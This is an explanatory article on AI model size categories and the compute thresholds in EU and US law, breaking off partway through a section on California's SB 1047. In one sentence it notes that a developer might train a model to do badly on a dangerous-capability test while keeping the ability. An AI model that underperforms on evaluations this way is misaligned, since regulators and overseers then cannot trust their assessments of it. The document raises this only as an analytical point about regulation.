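# Why size-based categories for AI models go out of date

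## What is a size-based category, and why do laws use one?

A size-based category sorts AI models by the number of adjustable values inside them or by the amount of calculation used to make them. Engineers and journalists use such categories informally when they call language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue it, "large" or "small". Other categories have legal force. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have tied duties, such as notifying a regulator, to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the models the company had released that year, some of them at the frontier of the field, fell below 10^26 calculations,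 the threshold US state laws use to define a "frontier model".

A model can be a frontier model in the ordinary sense but not in the legal sense. How that happens depends on what the size threshold measures and what lawmakers hoped it would indicate.

### What the number counts

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. Training sets the parameters' values. The developer's computers feed the model a piece of data, compare its prediction with the right answer, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and move on to the next piece. For a language model, the data is text, which software first splits into tokens. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study that also had Kaplan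 as first author, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, performed over the whole training run. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, and it would take longer in practice because chips run below their maximum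 speed.

Nobody has to tally the operations one by one. A short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter roughly once per token, in 2 operations: one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, so another 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* derived the figure this way. It left out the parameters that only encode tokens and their positions, and some computation that stays small unless the model processes passages that are very long relative to its width.

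Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) FLOP, or about 6.3 × 10^24. That is below the EU's line of 10^25 and about a sixteenth of 10^26. A model half as large, with 35 billion parameters, would reach the same total on 30 trillion tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) draws attention to this trade-off between parameters and data for a fixed amount of compute.

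In conversation, a model's "size" usually means its number of parameters. In law it mostly means training compute, which also depends on the amount of training text. Regulators sometimes convert between the two. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset typically takes 10^23 FLOP, a lower threshold that helps to identify general-purpose models. By the formula, that implies about 17 trillion tokens. The same model trained on a tenth of the text would fall well short of the threshold.

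### What the number stands for

Lawmakers are worried about harm, which a compute threshold measures only indirectly. It uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler add a step between compute and capability. In their account, compute correlates with loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts data), loss correlates with capability (what the model can do), and capability correlates with risk.

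The link between compute and loss is the strongest. More parameters let a model capture finer patterns, more text gives it more patterns to capture, and both require more compute. Researchers have found that loss falls very regularly as compute rises. They call these regularities scaling laws, but the laws summarize past experiments and are not guaranteed to continue.

The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that accuracy then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing marking. They may be right, but all-or-nothing marking is correct for many purposes, such as checking whether a sum is right or whether an autonomous car crashes. On a few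 tasks, models got worse as they grew, though further growth reversed the decline on some of these.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link between compute and capability on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute with the 6ND formula and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. Among models of the same period and developer group, those with ten times the compute had about 2.2 times the odds of answering correctly, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Across all 809 models it explained only about a third of the differences, and much of the rest was due to the developer's own techniques and the peculiarities of individual models. On this evidence, compute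 was a good proxy for capability in a rule aimed only at the very top of the field, but a poor one in a rule meant to sort the whole market. The sample ends in March 2025, before any of the models in Anthropic's disclosure came out.

The link between capability and risk is weaker still. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. But the damage also depends on who wants to misuse it, whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope with attacks. Some small programs are dangerous too. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that normally avoids poisonous compounds. Researchers reversed its goal, and in less than six hours it had proposed tens of thousands of poisons, including known biochemical agents. A threshold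 for large general-purpose models is not suited to regulating a program like that.

In a defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk, because none of the correlations in the chain is perfect.

### What a legal trigger needs

One reason to defend a crude proxy is that laws often use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way of deciding who must comply with which rules, and of exempting those for whom compliance would be too burdensome. It also warns that thresholds focus attention on what can be measured, even where the underlying risk cannot be. In an example from Heim and Koessler, the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with 44 million users can still cause harm, but regulators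 use the threshold to decide where to look.

A workable trigger for an AI rule should let developers find out before training whether the rule will apply, because some precautions, above all security against theft of the model, are needed during training. The measurement should be simple enough that companies and regulators do not end up litigating the result, and outsiders should be able to check it. The rule should also be narrow enough to spare university groups and small firms, which rarely have a compliance department.

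Compute can give earlier notice than a capability test. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully, and they can calculate the total compute beforehand from the architecture and the volume of data, as in the 70-billion-parameter case above. A capability test needs a model to test, and by then the developer has already spent the money.

Compute is also a single number, comparable across different chips and software. Capability tests are less consistent. In red-teaming, for instance, testers attack a model to find its weak points, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions. The industry has no agreed standard for which calculations to include when measuring compute, but a disagreement about what to count is easier to settle than one about what a model might be able to do.

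In principle, outsiders can check how much compute a developer uses, but in practice their ability to do so is limited. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, already bill by the chip-hour and can measure a customer's computing use without seeing the model's design or data. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it reviewed, including the EU and the US, relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

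The cost of training keeps the rule narrow. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They considered the rental price they used rather optimistic, and their estimates exclude staff and earlier experiments. A company that can spend $70 million on one run can presumably also afford to report it to a regulator.

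Both works add that compute is hard to game. A developer might train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test without removing the underlying ability, whereas cutting compute makes the model weaker. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm, and developers constantly improve their algorithms. Heim and Koessler class such improvement as natural progress rather than evasion. That is fair to the developers, but the regulation still doesn't cover a capable model that falls below the threshold.

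### A filter for deciding where to look

Heim and Koessler therefore recommend that a cheap, rough measurement trigger only light, provisional duties, and that heavier duties wait for better evidence. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold notifies the regulator, evaluates the model's capabilities and assesses the risks. The results, not the compute figure, then determine which safeguards the developer must maintain. Early precautions can lapse if the model turns out to be safe. Rules on copyright, privacy or discrimination in hiring apply regardless of compute, since those harms arise with models of any size. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes much the same position, describing a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and recommends that lawmakers include a way to update it.

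Heim and Koessler accept that direct estimates of risk and tests of capability track danger more closely than compute does. They argue for compute because nobody can yet carry out those estimates and tests early and cheaply enough to screen every model. The more recent *Beyond Training* (2026) still regards compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but not as a system for governing what happens afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more critical, citing the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage of training, as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks.

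A size threshold used as a first filter can produce a good many false alarms, but it should miss very few dangerous models. If it catches a harmless model, the evaluation that follows can correct the mistake, though this takes some time and money. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold gets no evaluation or assessment unless the law provides another way to include it, as the EU's does by allowing the European Commission to designate a model individually.

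### Two ways to go stale

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers models it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses models it was meant to cover. Any size threshold will produce some errors of both kinds on the day it takes effect. A category goes out of date when these errors grow while the threshold stays the same.

Suppose a legislature requires a yearly safety assessment from developers of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, at a time when only the three most powerful models exceed that threshold. Five years later, chips are far cheaper, and a mid-sized firm uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train an assistant that answers questions about household appliances. The rule has become over-inclusive, because the firm must do the assessment even though dozens of other models are more powerful.

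Now suppose that a neighbouring legislature chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because at the time only models above it could break into a well-defended computer network. Then a laboratory discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the compute, and uses it to build a model with that ability for 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule has become under-inclusive, because it does not apply to a model that the legislators meant it to cover.

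The appliance assistant and the network-breaking model took the same amount of compute, so any FLOP threshold a legislature sets will put both in the same category.

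## How have the words "large", "small" and "frontier" changed in meaning?

### From BERT-large to DeepSeek-V3

In October 2018, Google researchers introduced BERT, a text-reading model, in two sizes. BERT-base had 110 million parameters and BERT-large had 340 million. *BERT* (2018) presented these models as evidence about "extreme model sizes".

Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-2, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as "large-scale", and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI released smaller versions first because it feared misuse. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists a "small" one with 124 million parameters and a "medium" one with 355 million. So within a year after BERT appeared, OpenAI was calling a model slightly bigger than BERT-large "medium".

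*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, compared eight models of different sizes. It labelled the four smallest Small (125 million parameters), Medium (350 million), Large (760 million) and XL (1.3 billion). It named the other four by their parameter counts, up to the full GPT-3 at 175 billion. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-2 was over 100 times smaller than GPT-3.

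In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as BERT-large. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, says that "large" typically means billions to hundreds of billions of parameters, and that the definition is still evolving. BERT-large and the GPT-3 version labelled Large both fall below that range.

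### What counts as small

BERT-large and GPT-2 would both now count as small. The strictest recent definition, in *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025), runs from millions of parameters to a few hundred million, which includes BERT-large. *Less Is More* (2026), about building a language model into a phone app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion, which includes GPT-2 as well. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models it mentions has 0.6 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as BERT-large. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) reports definitions with limits of 3 billion, 7 billion and 24 billion.

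There is now also a "tiny" category below small. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of tiny language models, cites 2024 work that used the word for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2, which is in that size range, was called large-scale five years before that work.

Some papers define a small model by the device it can run on rather than by a number of parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user, and a large model as any other language model. It adds that, as of 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters could be considered small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar test based on consumer hardware, phones and other edge devices (ones that run the model themselves, without a data centre), but gives no figure.

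A device limits the size of a model mainly because the parameters have to fit in its memory. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) considers models that take up less than 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which means fewer than 4 billion parameters. Developers often compress models further for use on phones. At half a byte per parameter, 8 gigabytes would hold 16 billion parameters. The parameter limit therefore rises when phones get more memory or compression improves, even if the wording of the definition stays the same.

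Another approach compares a model with the largest ones of its time. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) cites a definition of small models as 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest. Relative to GPT-3, that means 1.75 to 17.5 billion parameters, so GPT-2 was already below the range by 2020. Relative to DeepSeek-V3, the range is 6.7 to 67 billion, and a model at the top of it would not fit on an ordinary phone. The survey itself uses a limit of 7 billion, because larger models typically need high-end chips, and it expects future small models to exceed this. The size of the largest models and the memory in phones grow at different rates, so even two relative definitions of "small" can increasingly disagree.

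### Total and active parameters

Some newer models have two parameter counts, the total and the number used to process each token. GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. An early example in *Assembly of Experts* (2025) is Mixtral-8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023. It has 46.7 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active for each token.

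DeepSeek-V3 takes this further, with 256 experts in each layer of this kind. The router scores them on how well they suit the token, picks the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches. Other parts of the model process every token, including some shared experts and the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. So although the router picks only one expert in thirty-two, about one parameter in eighteen is active (37 billion of 671 billion). The next token may go to different experts, so the computer must keep all 671 billion parameters available.

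DeepSeek-V3 has nearly four times as many total parameters as GPT-3, but only about a fifth as many active parameters. The total matters more for estimating how much memory the model needs, and the active count for estimating how much calculation it takes.

For the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, choosing the wrong count changes the result. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula C ≈ 6ND gives:

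With active parameters: 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With total parameters: 6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The lower figure is a third of the EU threshold, and the higher one is six times the threshold. The lower figure is right because the experts that the router does not select for a token do no calculation for it.

DeepSeek's own records of chip use confirm this. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act let developers estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. The Commission's worked example for the H100 uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes the chips achieve half of it. With those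 values, DeepSeek-V3 took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, again below the threshold. To reach the higher figure of 6 × 10^25 in the same time, the chips would have had to run at six times their peak speed. DeepSeek did part of the training in a lower-precision format that doubles the peak, but even at the doubled peak the chips could have performed only a third of that many operations.

The guidelines make the mistake easy to make. Their version of the formula uses the "total number of model parameters", and the only sign that developers of mixture-of-experts models shouldn't use it that way is the word "dense" in the sentence before. A footnote also gives a definition of "large" that is unrelated to any of the others. It counts a dense model as large if its parameters significantly outnumber one-twelfth of the tokens it can take in at once. For a model that takes in 128,000 tokens, that threshold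 is about 11,000 parameters, and BERT-large has some 30,000 times as many. The footnote may be an error, since the 2020 scaling-laws paper behind the formula applied this test to a model's width, which is a far smaller number than its parameter count.

Even for dense models, parameters are an unreliable guide to compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which by the formula took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. One of the Commission's examples, an unnamed language model with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This model has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters and would count as small under most of the definitions above, yet it took more compute to train.

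### How "frontier" acquired a number

"Frontier" originally had no connection with size. The Making Science Public blog post *Frontier AI* (2023) traces "frontier technology" to a 1955 article on guided missiles and finds the phrase "frontier AI" in news reports from 2018. Several of these reports were Chinese and used the phrase neutrally to refer to advanced research.

The term "frontier AI" took on a more alarming meaning in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) applied it to highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. In principle, the paper's definition of frontier AI depends on how dangerous a model is, not on how it ranks against other models. But nobody could reliably predict which models would turn out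 dangerous, so the paper suggested starting with those that advance the state of the art. It called frontier AI a "dynamic category", whose membership would change as algorithms improved and as society got better at defending itself.

Other definitions that year were explicitly relative to existing models. Later in July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote the safe development of models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that covers only models that don't exist yet. In November, 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The declaration also includes narrow systems with harmful capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues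 had deliberately excluded these, giving tools that search for toxic compounds as an example. A program like MegaSyn could therefore be frontier AI under the declaration but not under their definition.

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. In an appendix, they considered several ways to tighten it, including covering any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. They liked the simplicity of this option but warned that as algorithms improved, models below the threshold would become more likely to be dangerous. They found none of the options fully satisfying.

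The EU's AI Act later used the idea of a frontier to define its upper tier, though not the word. According to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a model belongs in that tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of models above 10^25 FLOP. US state laws instead put a number, 10^26 FLOP, in their definition of "frontier model".

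Outside the law, "frontier" still has a relative meaning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability and expressly sets no threshold for parameters or compute. The boundary moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. The definition also covers systems built on the leading models, such as robots and teams of software agents.

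### Objections to the terms

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, complained that researchers make sweeping claims about large language models without saying which models they mean, and proposed a definition. Under it, a large language model models text and can generate it, has been trained on at least a billion tokens, and is used as a basis for other tasks. Because "large" here describes the training data, TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 4.4 million parameters, qualifies.

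This has an advantage, since developers can shrink a model and keep most of its performance, and it would be odd if that changed its category. But Rogers and Luccioni acknowledge that a billion tokens is an arbitrary line, and it has also dated, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the Commission's list had 36,000 times that much training data. The "language" part of the term has dated too. Anderljung and colleagues remarked in 2023 that "LLM" was becoming outdated because several leading models could also handle images.

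Rogers and Luccioni object to "frontier model" because it adds only "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" to the idea of a foundation model, a criterion that its proposers concede is vague. Other critics object to what the word implies. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argues that the American frontier gave people a "permission structure" for imperialism and exploitation, and that the metaphor could do the same for AI. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) calls for rejecting the term.

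Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was due to take part, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the British government had let the industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who later co-led the World Internet Conference report, asked for the source. The 2018 news reports count against the claim about coinage but not against the complaint about the agenda, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did help write the July 2023 paper.

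The case for keeping "frontier" is that people need a word for whichever models are currently the most advanced. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls it very helpful for that purpose, but cautions that governance should not deal with those models alone. Rogers and Luccioni think it unrealistic to impose one definition of "large language model" on everybody, and ask authors to state or cite the one they are using. That is good advice for researchers, but companies subject to a law all need the same definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that the choice of definition can affect whether a legal framework is enforceable.

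### Relative words and fixed numbers

"Frontier", in its ordinary sense, is a relative term like "newest". There are always some frontier models, but they change from year to year. GPT-3 was one in 2020 but is far from being one now. A fixed threshold such as "more than 300 million parameters" still describes BERT-large as accurately as it did in 2018, but a model that size is no longer considered large.

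A relative definition makes a poor legal test in some respects. A developer planning a training run can't be sure how good its rivals' models will be by the time it finishes. A model can also drop out of the category because a competitor releases a better one, even though it is no less dangerous than before. If the best models of one year can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and two years later the twentieth-best model can too, a rule for only the most advanced models would not cover the twentieth-best.

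A fixed number spares the developer that uncertainty, and it still covers a model after others have overtaken it. But people usually choose the number because it separates the leading models from the rest at the time, and that can stop being true. In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to meet a relative test, so the test remains even if the number stops matching it. The US state laws use the relative word "frontier" as a label but define it by a fixed number. According to Kaplan's disclosure, some of the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the label and the definition no longer cover the same models.

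## Which compute thresholds did lawmakers choose, and why those numbers?

Lawmakers have mainly used two thresholds. The EU's upper tier of models begins at 10^25 FLOP, and most US measures since 2023 begin at 10^26. Both numbers date from the last months of 2023, when the training compute of the largest known model fell between them.

The table lists the measures by date. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the fourth column relies mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses that database, as does *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

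| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Known models above it at the time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | None above 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU, agreed December 2023, enacted June 2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Gemini Ultra and GPT-4o, among others | In force, number unchanged |
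| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26 and $100 million in compute; 3 × 10^25 and $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, means of shutdown, yearly audits | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Framework (US, January 2025) | 10^26 | Export controls on "controlled models" | None | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| Commission guidelines (EU, July 2025) | 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Likely status as a general-purpose model; documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | GPT-3 (2020) and many since | In use, not legally binding |
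| SB 53 (California, September 2025) | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, signed December 2025, later amended) | 10^26, with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports | The same three | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, July 2026) | 10^26, as in California | Similar duties, plus compulsory outside evaluation | The same three, as of May 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
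| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026) | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside verification for the biggest developers | The same three, as of May 2026 | Before a House committee in September 2026 |

### The US order of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report to the government. The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that people could use for dangerous purposes. These companies had to report on training runs under way or planned, on who held the finished parameters and how they protected them, and on the results of red-teaming. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made biological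 weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, influenced real events, or could copy itself.

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models this covered and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA. Most US laws now use the 10^26 figure, which was originally a temporary threshold.

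The section of the order that sets these figures gives no reason for either. Anderljung and colleagues had already used the larger one, 10^26, as an example in their appendix three months earlier. It was also well above the compute that companies were known to have used to train any model. Kumar and Manning estimate that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that all the notable models of that year together took 1.35 × 10^26. A single training run at the threshold would have used about three-quarters as much compute as all of them combined.

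The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order also commissions a study of the biosecurity risks from models trained on biological data, which suggests its drafters thought such a model could be dangerous at a size where a chatbot would not be. MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, proposed thousands of poisons, which supports that view. But if the danger from a given amount of compute depends this much on the training data, a single threshold for all other models is also a rough measure.

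The order set a third figure, for hardware. Owners had to report any computing cluster whose chips sat in one data centre, shared a fast network and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed the European Commission uses for them. Such a cluster would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or a little over three weeks at half speed. The government would therefore have known about any site able to complete a threshold-sized run within weeks, before a run began.

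President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At that point no publicly known model had crossed 10^26, although the order had already required companies to report plans for larger runs. CSIS finds that 10^26 is still the reference point for most state bills.

### The EU's presumption

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed the order. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, whether to regulate the developers of the underlying models at all was one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks. CSIS reports that national governments in particular were reluctant to do so, and that the negotiators used the US threshold as a benchmark. They set the EU threshold at a tenth of the US one.

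Unlike the US order, the Act has a published rationale, in one of the recitals that explain its articles. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, judged relative to the most advanced models. It says that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood only after release, whereas compute is known earlier and is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The recital therefore calls for an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

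This explains the use of compute but not the choice of 10^25. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, partly explains the number. It describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler estimated about $7 million for chip rental alone. By either estimate, the threshold excluded most universities and small firms when the Act was drafted.

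Crossing the threshold creates a presumption, which the developer can try to rebut. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. If the presumption stands, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The developer of an open-source model also loses the Act's exemption from some documentation duties.

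The Commission can also designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria that include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is below the threshold and so isn't presumed to belong to the tier, but the Commission could still add it.

### Why the lines are ten times apart

The US threshold was twice Gemini Ultra's training compute, and the EU's was a fifth of it. This difference fits each measure's purpose.

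The EU was regulating products on its market and wanted extra duties for the most capable of them, so its threshold had to be low enough for some existing models to exceed it. No known model had reached 10^26 when the Act became law in June 2024. If the EU had chosen that number, the upper tier would have been empty until someone trained a larger model or the Commission designated one below the threshold.

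The US order was mainly a way to get information about the models companies were about to build. The threshold could therefore be higher than any existing model had reached, because the duty to report began when a company planned a large enough training run. Setting it just above the existing models let the government learn about the next generation without requiring reports on the current one.

Neither text gives this explanation for the gap. It is inferred from the duties each text imposes and from the size of the models at the time. The Commission's account supports the EU half of the explanation, since it ties systemic risk to being among the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or having an equivalent impact. The EU's lower number is therefore not a finding that danger begins at a tenth of the US threshold.

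A tenfold increase in compute also took fairly little time. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for frontier models. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, and Gemini Ultra's successor would have reached the US threshold in about six months. Reaching it took longer, and the largest model of 2024 in their data, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra. By April 2025, nearly 18 months after the order, they counted two public models above 10^26.

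Because of this gap, the EU threshold covers many more models than the American one. As of May 2026, CSIS reports three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU's presumption would cover about six times as many. A year earlier, Kumar and Manning had counted about 30 models above 10^25. The two works evidently count different sets of models, but in both, most models above the EU threshold fall below the American one.

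### A lower EU figure for general-purpose models

The AI Act also places lighter duties on general-purpose models as a whole. It originally set no compute threshold for them, and defines them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A recital adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general enough.

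In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that turned this into a compute figure, 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the draft had suggested 10^22. For a billion-parameter model, the change raised the implied amount of training text from about 1.7 trillion tokens to about 17 trillion, so the choice of threshold depended on how much text counts as "a large amount of data".

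Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* explains that, besides meeting the compute threshold, a model must be able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. The law firm still expects the test to capture some specialised systems as well as the well-known language models. GPT-3 passed 10^23 in 2020, so this threshold never separated frontier models from the rest. The US order's threshold for biological models happens to be the same number, but it served a very different purpose.

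Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores their compute threshold risks enforcement action.

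### Pressure to change 10^25

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, and by July 2025 it was under pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who favoured a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September.

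Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, but DeepSeek's result is a reason to lower it or to rely more on other criteria.

In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold without improving the criteria would reduce the burden on developers of ordinary models, but would do little to catch capable models that used less compute.

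Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). That summer the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The threshold is still 10^25 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, whose version of 27 July 2026 includes those amendments.

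Six days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). When enforcement began, the threshold was still the number that negotiators had chosen two and a half years earlier and called "initial".

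### California's first attempt

The next US attempt to use 10^26 was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered new versions of such models if the fine-tuning (further training on additional data) took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

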